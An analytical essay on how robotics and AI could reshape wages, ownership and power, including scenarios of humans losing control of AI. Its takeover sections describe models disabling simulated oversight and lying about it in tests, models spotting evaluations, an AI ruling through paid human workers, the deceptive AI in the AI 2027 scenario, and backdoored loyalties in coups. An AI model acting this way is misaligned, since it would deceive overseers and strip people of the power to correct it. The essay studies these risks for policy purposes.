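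Ownership may matter less than this suggests, because robots could make goods cheap enough for everyone to have plenty. People benefited from cheap cloth without owning textile mills. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, the owners could give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living by handing over 1% of what they produced.

But the people who bought cheap cloth had wages. Korinek and Suh measure wages in goods, so the 64% fall in their example already accounts for lower prices. Food and housing also need land and energy, and a family that wanted a field for wheat would have to outbid someone who wanted to cover it with solar panels.

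The objection is right about people with some secure income, because falling prices would let even a small income buy a lot. People with no income would depend on the owners' generosity or on the government. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, since the economy would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. Binder is more worried that governments would stop needing their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and compares such governments to oil states whose rulers can ignore the population.

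Workers today can strike, and most governments depend on their taxes. Once machines do all the work, owners would lose nothing from a strike, so people without property would have little power to enforce a promise to share. This strengthens Korinek and Lockwood's case for setting up public shareholdings early. The shares will pay modest returns if AI disappoints, but if it transforms the economy, people will already have a legal claim to part of the output before their wages fall.

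## How humans could lose control of AI, and what part robots play

A law that gives everyone a share of what robots produce helps only if somebody can still enforce it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems and the machines they run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses a similar definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

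Several other bad outcomes resemble a loss of control but leave humans in control. If a humanoid falls on a worker, that is an accident, because somebody can switch the robot off and its maker can correct the fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped their trials when Astra's movements damaged equipment, so the robot was unsafe, but they had not lost control of it. If a criminal attacks someone with a drone, or a few people command all the robots, the machines are still under human control.

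Policymakers don't agree on where to draw the line. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, research papers and other industries. A bill in the US Senate would count any AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which might include a robot that leaves a mug on the table instead of hanging it on a peg. Stix and colleagues sort events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop:

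- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

This scale helps distinguish accidents from emergencies, but it doesn't cover a future in which people live comfortably and can never again change how the world is run. Stix and colleagues deliberately left that possibility out because it is so uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call it permanent disempowerment and treat it as a separate outcome from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They point out that evidence for one of these outcomes isn't automatically evidence for another.

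People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this. For example, if faulty AI systems permanently wrecked the power grid and the banks, neither people nor the AI would be in charge.

### A sudden seizure of power

In the sudden form of loss of control, AI systems with goals of their own take power against people's wishes. The usual argument runs roughly as follows:

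1. Developers build very capable AI systems that make and carry out long plans.
2. Some of these systems end up with goals their developers didn't intend.
3. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.
4. So some systems will try to gain power and avoid being stopped.
5. At least one attempt succeeds.

There is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, at least in simple systems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a game-playing AI trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. Until then, nobody could tell that it had learned to reach a location rather than the coin.

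It is less certain that an AI with unintended goals would seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that power could be useful to a system with some other aim, but point out that this depends on the system and its constraints. For example, a system that only works on one short task gains little from owning a data centre. In laboratory tests, researchers have told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These results show that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

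The claim that an AI could succeed in escaping human control is the hardest step to support. In February 2026, the report judged that no current system could cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. But it also said that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7-fold by December. Some tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now old. The judgement is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. To cause a loss of control, though, newer models would have to combine many abilities over a long time without anybody stopping them. Experts still disagree about whether this is plausible.

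### Institutions that stop needing people

Loss of control could also happen without any AI trying to take power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could be enough:

1. Economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people's interests.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without people's labour and thought.
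3. AI will replace much of that labour and thought, since companies and countries that insist on using people will fall behind.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, and AI will make them more effective at pursuing whatever harmful incentives they already have.
5. Problems will spread, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.
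6. People will eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and won't be able to reverse this.

Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mostly because they work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, the supply chain could keep running, but nothing would guarantee that people still got coffee.

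Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Many people might happily accept relative disempowerment. That is part of the danger, because they would have little influence left by the time absolute disempowerment arrived.

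The premise that institutions serve people because they need people's labour is plausible but probably overstated. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote, and governments rely on human officials to pay them and human police to enforce the law. If machines did those jobs, carrying out an election result would depend on machines. The argument is therefore strongest for a society that has automated its government as well as its economy.

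Robots would matter more for some parts of this process than for others.

| What institutions need people for | Could software replace them without robots? |
|---|---|
| Administration, analysis and legal drafting | Mostly |
| News, entertainment and companionship | Mostly |
| Taxes on wages | Only the share that comes from desk work |
| Building, farming, nursing and repairs | No |
| Policing and military service | Surveillance and planning, but little of the physical force |

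The last row may be the most important. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd, or can stand aside and let the government fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and autonomous military units would weaken this check. Armed drones don't need humanlike hands, so governments could stop depending on soldiers well before robots can do the work of plumbers. But as long as people do most physical work, they can still shut down a country with a general strike.

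People might notice and vote to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For instance, if the government gives everyone a share of AI profits, people get an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. This is a problem for public payments, but it doesn't show that every remedy fails. People would depend less on the government if they had a right to the payments than if a minister could cancel them.

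*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, new laws or the collapse of governments that favour automation, and any of these might slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure against human influence, but they don't estimate how strong it would be compared with people's resistance. They do suggest ways to start measuring it, such as tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

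### Does an AI need robots to take power?

It is tempting to think that AI can't take over because it has no hands. Put more carefully, the argument is this:

1. AI runs on chips, which need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement.
2. People do most of the physical work that this takes.
3. An AI that got rid of people before machines could replace them would soon shut down.
4. So no AI can take power until robots are ready.

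The first two premises are true. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives examples of what they do, such as dealing with a jammed machine at a mine in Chile or crawling under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable.

The third premise is also nearly true. Some solar-powered computers might run for years without maintenance, but they would slowly break down, and no one would replace them.

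The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because an AI could take power without getting rid of anybody. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes this distinction. An AI could rule without any robots if it relied on people for physical work such as repairing power stations, as human rulers do. It would need machines that work independently of humans to rule a world without people.

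Even without robots, an AI with internet access and money could pay people to do a lot of physical work. Companies already hire contractors by email, and a contractor who gets clear instructions and prompt payment may not ask who the client is. It could also persuade people, or become such a useful adviser that they follow its recommendations.

Lee thinks an AI could theoretically run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Davidson and Hadshar, however, expect AI to direct factory workers in much the same way. Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes workers coached by phone as a possible step towards a robot economy that AI then takes over. If millions of people already took instructions from an AI at work, they might have no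 clear moment at which to refuse.

Keeping power would be harder for the AI than gaining it, because it would need the cooperation of a great many workers. Those who turned against it could strike, quit or cut off its electricity. Cotra argues that once AI depends on only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group that it had coerced or won over could be enough to keep it in power. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people AI depends on.

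A simple formula shows what such tracking could reveal. If the number of people AI depends on halves every $T$ years, it falls from $H_0$ to $H_1$ after

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_0}{H_1}\right)$$

years. Going from 30 million people to 3,000 takes about 13 halvings. If the number halved every two years, that would take about 27 years, and if it halved every six months, less than seven. Nobody has measured the starting number or how fast it is falling. Lee also doubts that it could get as low as a few thousand before robots could do everything, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world.

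Causing human extinction would require much more than taking power. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study by the research organisation RAND. The team expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause, but they couldn't rule it out. People are numerous and spread out, and a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, human helpers who kept its actions hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people.

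This is a good argument against extinction by accident or in a single blow. It is a much weaker reason to think people will stay in control, because the RAND team didn't set out to study that. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could wait until it had the robots. The reply assumes that people would never regain control, which is less certain while the AI still depends on them.

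In AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario about the near future, a deceptive AI first gains influence by being useful to the US government, then helps the government build robots quickly, partly to keep ahead of China. The AI attacks people only when it has enough robots to replace them. The scenario shows why a lack of robots might delay an attack without preventing a takeover, though it is not evidence that these events will happen.

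### When AI could do without people

Self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems and machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. In January 2026, Cotra proposed testing for it by asking whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, repair the robots that did this work, and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

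The test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI clever enough to run a power station through robots could still fail if the station had no robots and people did the maintenance. Cotra doesn't think the distinction will matter for long, because she expects companies to automate each step of AI production as soon as they can. She thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

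Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens. The two disagree about three main things.

One open question is whether robots mostly lack good bodies or good control. Cotra thinks control is the bigger problem, and that better AI would therefore make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks human hands are far ahead of robot hands, and that robots break too often. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however well it moves. The autumn 2026 experiments support both of them, since better models did much more with the same arm but still struggled with tasks like inserting a plug. Nobody has published evidence that general-purpose humanoids can work for years without much repair.

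They also disagree about scale. Lee thinks going from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones would take 10 to 20 years. He cites Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't. Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that factories could expand faster than Lee expects if demand suddenly jumped. If production reached 3 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, companies would have made more than 100 million by around 2036. This assumes that robots become good enough by the end of 2027 to cause that jump in demand.

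The third disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Such training seems likely for the chip factories, but less likely for a small supplier of valves that the factories also need.

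The last few jobs matter more for self-sufficiency than for economic growth. In Binder's growing economy, people can do the tasks that robots can't, but self-sufficient AI would have no people to turn to. If it needs $n$ kinds of work and has a chance $p$ of being able to do each, the chance that it can do them all is

$$P = p^n$$

If an economy needs 1,000 kinds of work to survive, and AI has a 99.9% chance of being able to do each one without people, the chance that it can do them all is only 37%. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the chances aren't independent and an AI could redesign a process to avoid a step it couldn't do. Even so, an economy could grow extremely fast on robot labour and still be unable to survive without people.

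In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. At supremacy, the sector would produce more if the people left. She points out that no major sector has reached even adequacy. Farming, for example, uses tractors and combine harvesters but would still produce nothing without farmers.

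Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and could reach supremacy a few years later. She expects AI production, which includes mines, factories and power stations, to follow once companies have deployed enough AI and built enough robots. That step is the most doubtful, because it relies on AI systems that don't exist yet to solve all the physical problems. But if she is right about the order, AI would for a time be far better than people at research and still depend on them for electricity.

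### Would slow robotics protect people?

During that period, AI's need for human labour would give people some protection. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would have a reason to keep people alive and the economy working. People would also have more chances to notice something wrong and refuse to help. On this view, slow progress in robotics is useful because it gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI trustworthy before AI can do without human labour.

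This protection does nothing against an AI that rules through people, and little against gradual disempowerment in offices, the media and government. It also works only if the AI plans sensibly. A system that pursued a badly chosen goal without considering where its electricity came from could do enormous damage and then stop working. People could also come to depend on AI. If hospitals and water supplies relied on it, people would find it hard to switch off, even if it had no robots.

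A very capable AI might also find a faster way to replace human labour than building robots. Some readers of Forethought's note suggested engineering small creatures that multiply as fast as fruit flies and whose mass could be turned into large working animals, much as larvae turn into adult insects. The animals, which wouldn't need gears or a worldwide supply chain, would then build factories.

Nobody has built creatures like these. If their mass doubled every three days, one kilogram would become a million tonnes in about 90 days. But like real flies, they would need food that something else had grown, and they would also have to make chips unless the AI could run without them.

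Cotra still takes seriously the possibility that AI could become self-sufficient by using biological machines, and thinks these could arrive before enough robots exist. Lee thinks they might take decades to develop. They disagree mostly about how quickly an AI much more intelligent than any human could invent new technology, and there is no direct evidence about that. Slow progress in robotics therefore protects people better against AI of roughly human ability than against AI far beyond it. Even the more capable AI would probably need human help with its early experiments, which would give people a chance to notice them.

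General-purpose robots would remove much of the protection that people get from AI's dependence on them. Once robots could mine, build and repair as well as people, an AI that controlled them would no longer need people's cooperation. AI failures could also cause physical harm directly through robots, whereas a chatbot with a bad goal has to get somebody to act on its words.

The risk grows when many robots run the same model. If a million human guards received a terrible order, some would probably refuse, but a million robots running the same model could all obey it. They could also all fail in the same way after one bad update. Using different models in different robots would reduce this risk, but companies would lose some of the savings from maintaining a single model.

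People could still control capable robots. The robots need charging, and their owners can limit what they do and which systems they can reach. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, a cleaning robot doesn't need permission to update other robots' software, and a model that runs a robot factory doesn't also need to run the power station that supplies it. Such limits would preserve some of the protection that robots' clumsiness provides now, as long as competition didn't lead companies to drop the limits.

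### Tests and standards for robot safety

Most work on robot safety deals with more ordinary dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots followed three laws, the first of which was not to harm humans. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build those laws into a robot because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. With language models, developers can now give a robot's model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, and test whether it helps the model recognise harmful actions.

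The tests measure semantic safety, which requires understanding what a situation means. A collision sensor can stop an arm from hitting a child, but it can't detect the danger of leaving a knife within the child's reach. Google DeepMind's model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reasons about possible harm before it acts, while separate low-level systems prevent collisions.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on records of real injuries and adds generated videos. In some questions, the model reads about a situation and chooses the most likely injury. Others test whether it respects physical limits on what the robot can do. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), training models to reason about safety helped them keep to these limits. But the tests still found weaknesses in handling images, video and limits specific to a robot's body, and in models that were small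 or had little time to think. Models have improved since these tests, so the exact gaps have probably changed.

Industrial safety standards require far more reliability than a benchmark can show. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by how rarely they fail dangerously. At the second of its four levels, a system that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot's model made one safety judgement every minute, and each mistake counted as a dangerous failure, the model could get at most one in 60 million wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 180 million consecutive correct judgements. ISO 13849-1 sets similar levels for machinery. Engineers usually meet these requirements with simple, separate devices, such as emergency stops, because they can analyse every way those devices might fail.

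Even an emergency stop is more complicated with a humanoid robot. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over, possibly onto someone. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance.

These tests and standards provide very little evidence about loss of control. ASIMOV measures whether a model can recognise harm, but a misaligned model could recognise harm and cause it anyway. A good score also might not predict how the model behaves outside tests, because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. If people lost control gradually, every robot could pass every safety test and never injure anyone, yet still be part of an economy that people no longer influenced.

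Independent hardware limits, such as a force limit that software can't change, are more relevant because they work whatever the model's goals are. But a force limit applies to one robot at a time, and a robot can help run a power station or a chip factory without using much force. To learn about loss of control, testers would have to check whether people could stop or redirect a whole fleet while the model running it was trying to finish its work, and whether the factories and hospitals that relied on the fleet could cope while it was off.

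## Outcomes between shared abundance and loss of control

Even if people can always stop a fleet of robots, it matters which people they are. A government could have perfect control of a million robots and use them to ignore its own citizens. That future is neither shared abundance nor loss of control. Four variables make such outcomes easier to compare:

- The lag is the number of years between AI doing most desk work and robots doing most manual work.
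- Growth is how quickly robots multiply, measured by their doubling time.
- Command covers who owns the robots and who can give them orders. These aren't always the same people, because a family could own a cleaning robot whose manufacturer can change its software overnight.
- Obedience is how dependably the robots do what the people in command want.

Shared abundance requires dependable robots, and either widespread ownership of them or laws that make the owners share the gains. A sudden takeover requires AI systems that disobey, and it becomes much easier once robots have caught up and AI can do without human labour. Gradual loss of control could happen even if every machine obeyed, because companies and governments could stop needing people.

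Lag and growth mostly affect when an outcome arrives, but they also determine how long people have to change course. Over a four-year parliamentary term, output rises by about an eighth if it grows 3% a year, and sixteenfold if it doubles every year. At the faster rate, a new law on robot ownership could be out of date before the next election. Obedience in robots isn't always good for the public, since a dictator would also want robots that never refuse an order.

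Between the two extremes are at least four scenarios:

| Scenario | Lag | Growth | Command | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Long | Slow | Employers and AI companies | Matters less, since people do the physical work |
| Robots spread place by place | Different in each place | Moderate | Mostly the companies that run the robots | High wherever robots may work |
| A few people command the robots | Short | Fast | One government or a small group | High, at least towards that group |
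| Governments slow the build-out | Short or long | Limited by law | Whoever the law permits | More time to improve it |

### AI supervisors and human hands

Suppose a restaurant chain's AI plans the menus, orders the food and tells each cook through an earpiece what to do next. The office staff have lost their jobs, but robots can't yet cook. Forethought expects something like this as the first stage of an industrial explosion, with perhaps a tenfold rise in physical output. It is less sure about wages. Manual workers' pay might rise, but perhaps not if many former office workers wanted manual jobs. Wages might also become more equal, because workers who follow an AI's instructions can more easily replace one another.

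Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a model of this situation. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that requires a body on the spot. By this definition, surgery and classroom teaching are physical. Total output is

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau)\, I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

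where $P$ is what the physical sector produces, $I$ is what the intelligence sector produces, $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector, and $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu assume that $\rho$ is $-0.67$, which means that the two sectors need each other. Even a perfect recipe doesn't produce dinner without a cook, and each improvement to the recipe helps less than the one before. They call this intelligence saturation.

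As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it affects wages in two opposite ways. Better planning makes each manual worker more productive, but former office workers also crowd into manual jobs, where they have to share the same kitchens, tools and lorries. With the paper's baseline values and a fixed amount of AI, the equations give these results:

| Intelligence tasks that AI does | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
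|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.97 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 72% | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.21 | 0.75 |
| All | 100% | 4.35 | 0.70 |

The wage rises by a third and then loses about three-quarters of that gain, although output keeps growing.

The final wage depends heavily on $\rho$, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in US manufacturing. If remote services could replace in-person ones more easily ($\rho = -0.1$), for instance if patients accepted an app instead of a physiotherapist, the final wage would be 37% below the starting one. If in-person services were harder to replace ($\rho = -1$), it would be 27% above. Doubling physical capital, such as equipment, would raise the final wage from 0.70 to 0.94.

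The amount of AI also affects wages. If it doubles every six months while AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise throughout and then level off. Under the baseline values, with unlimited AI and no extra machines, the wage would end up almost seven times as high as in the last row of the table.

Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights to illustrate a rise and fall in wages, so these numbers aren't forecasts. They suggest, very roughly, that computers had automated 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. At that level, nearly half of workers in the model have physical jobs, while they count about 30% in the actual workforce. The model is a good reason to think that manual wages could rise before they fall, but it can't show where the economy is in that sequence.

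Prices give some support to the idea of a long lag. Adjusted for inflation, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved about every 13 years. The price of a given AI ability halves roughly every six months. Over five years at those rates, the AI would become a thousand times cheaper and the robot about a quarter cheaper. Buildings also take time to construct. Körding and Marinescu note in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take over two years on average.

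But industrial arms are a mature product, and newer kinds of robot have become cheaper much faster. Chinese robot dogs cost over 90% less than Boston Dynamics' version, according to Denain and Rivière. One reader of Körding and Marinescu's article also objected that AI could design robots and the factories to make them, which is a serious objection to using the model for the long run. In the model, physical capital mostly helps workers, as a lorry helps a driver, but a robot that did the driver's whole job would affect wages very differently. The model therefore describes the period when physical labour is scarce but doesn't show how long that period would last.

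In Kording and Marinescu's baseline model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of people who work in intelligence jobs falls, so a fall in that share would be an early sign that wages could fall. In late 2025, they interpreted the available data as showing that the share was steady or rising, which in their model means that automation was still pushing wages up.

### One city at a time

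Robots could also be ready for some places years before they are ready for others. A robot that works well in a dry, orderly warehouse might fail in a rainy street, so its maker has to test it in each new setting and often needs permission to use it there. Driverless cars are the best precedent because they are robots that already do paid work among the public.

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009, and its sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

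That is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from Waymo itself. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers might have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June equal about 45 minutes of the country's driving.

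On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

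A robot can be safer than people on average and still do something that hardly any person would do, and regulators may care more about that than about the average. When many robots run the same software, a problem with some of them can also lead a company to restrict all of them. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide, whereas a human driver's bad mistake in one state doesn't stop people from driving in another.

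Robots that handle objects may spread faster than cars did. A factory owner can fence off a robot arm without a city's permission, and a dropped box rarely hurts anybody. Figure's robots completed 56% of their tasks in unfamiliar homes, which also suggests that new places are less of an obstacle than they used to be. But a household robot has to touch almost everything, which may be harder than a car's main task of avoiding contact.

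Place-by-place growth can start slowly and then speed up. A company that opened in five cities in its first year and doubled the number of openings every year would be in 155 cities after five years. The key measure is how long each new place takes, from the first trial to unsupervised work. If the tenth hospital takes a robot company as long as the first, robots will spread gradually, and workers and governments will have time to adjust. If the tenth takes a week, the company has mostly solved the problem of getting robots to work in new places, and the supply of robots will affect how fast they spread more than local trials will.

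### A few people in command

Binder is worried about a fast build-out because of what it could do to power, both between countries and within them. Between countries, military strength depends on industry, and an automated industry would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A small country with automated factories could therefore have more firepower than a much larger one without them. If output doubles every $D$ years and one country starts $L$ years before an equal rival, its output is larger by a factor of

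$$2^{L/D}$$

If industrial output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives a country four times the output of a rival that started at the same size. If output doubles every two years, the same lead gives only twice as much. Starting size matters just as much. With yearly doubling, a country that began with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the whole two-year lead to draw level.

In Binder's calculation, the ratio stays at four as long as both countries grow at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers growth that keeps speeding up. If output doubled yearly at first and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a country with a two-year lead would have about 6 times its rival's output when the rival started, and about 16 times a year later. Forethought argues that the leader could eventually produce over 99% of the world's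 output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to.

Other countries would probably respond if one country began to outgrow them. A commenter on a forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a big enough head start in AI, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be difficult to meet, because new factories and power stations are hard to hide. Rivals might also catch up in AI while the leader was still building, which would stop the gap from growing.

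The country with the best AI might not lead in robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. It could hold down consumption to reinvest more, and ignore local objections to new plants. China also has an advantage in Denain and Rivière's building times, with factories ready more than a year sooner than in most Western countries. A country with a one-year lead in AI could lose it while building a single factory. But democracies can also build quickly when they feel threatened, as the United States did with tanks and planes in the Second World War.

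Binder worries that citizens would lose their leverage over their own rulers if full automation meant that rulers no longer needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. He warns that it "could make every state a petrostate".

Norway is a counterexample. It has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one. Oil money makes it easier for rulers to ignore people but doesn't force them to, and a country's existing institutions make a big difference. Norway's government still relies on human police, judges and soldiers, however, so its example doesn't show what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

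A small group might also take power by force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that anybody who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate, and argue that AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers:

- An institution's leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law.
- Somebody could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later uses.
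- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Robots would supply the physical force, and the plotters might need only armed drones and ground vehicles, not millions of humanoids. Governments can make this harder with fairly ordinary measures, such as giving the army and the police different AI systems, letting outside experts inspect those systems, and training them to refuse illegal orders. A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the paper argued that an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, since the plotters couldn't easily use people to keep the AI in check. That seems right, and the risk gives even selfish leaders a reason to hesitate, though some would underestimate it.

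One early sign would be a government buying thousands of armed robots that a single office commands and nobody outside that office can inspect. The number of robots matters less than how many people could refuse to carry out an order.

### Could governments slow the build-out?

Governments could require a licence for each robot factory, limit how many robots an industry may use, or sign a treaty that caps the production of robots or chips. People who lost their jobs to machines might demand such rules, and so might governments afraid of falling behind. *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists how intense regulation will be among the main open questions about rapid growth.

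Binder expects rules to slow robots down but not to stop them, because factories could move. If one US state bans robots, the state next door gets the factories. If the United States gives up robots and China doesn't, China ends up with far more industry. If both give them up, they still have to stop every other country from using them, and any country that allowed robots would be much richer within a few years. Binder concludes that at least one country would allow them.

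Some country probably would defect, but it matters which one. Suppose the defector has 1% of the world's industry. It would need 6.6 doublings to match today's world output. If the first doubling takes about five years, as Binder estimates for the United States, and the rest take a year each, catching up would take more than ten years. Other countries would have time to notice and respond, and at first the defector would depend on them for advanced chips and precision gears, which few countries make. A country with a quarter of the world's industry would need only two doublings, or about six years, and would be much harder to cut off. A treaty could therefore survive a small country's defection for years, but probably not the departure of the United States or China.

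Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent, since only nine countries have them although many more could have built them. But robots would make their owners rich, which nuclear weapons don't, so the temptation to cheat would be much stronger. Robot factories would also be harder to define. An inspector can recognise weapons-grade uranium, but a plant that makes gears for robots may also make them for other machinery.

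Slowing robots is easier than banning them. California allowed driverless cars on city streets but kept them off freeways, and it didn't need another state's agreement. Kording and Marinescu also see a case for slowing automation, to give countries time to build the equipment that former office workers would need. Slowing automation would reduce growth somewhat, but by less if intelligence saturates, because the extra AI would have added little.

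Delay harms people who are poor or ill and would benefit from cheaper goods. Rules can also concentrate power. If only three companies get a licence to make robots, they will have fewer competitors, and the officials who grant the licences will have a lot of influence over them.

The most informative early sign would be an agreement between the largest economies to count and inspect something scarce, such as advanced chips or precision gears. A ban in one country would be much less informative, because the factories could move to another.

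### Published forecasts

When Denain and Rivière published their study in April 2026, they also launched ten forecasting questions with Metaculus. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a page that collects one forecaster's questions, includes most of them. These were some of the estimates in early December 2026:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
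| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 robot dogs in a war zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| What share of precision gear reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will count in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
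| By what date could general-purpose robots put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |

Most of these groups are too small to trust much. The estimate for drone deliveries equals the number that Amazon alone expects to make each year by the end of the decade, so the forecasters may have adopted the company's target. The estimate for ground vehicles seems reasonable. Ukraine used about 15,000 in 2025 and expected to use 30,000 in 2026, so reaching a million in 2030 would require the number to double about every nine or ten months, which is close to the recent growth rate for robot dogs.

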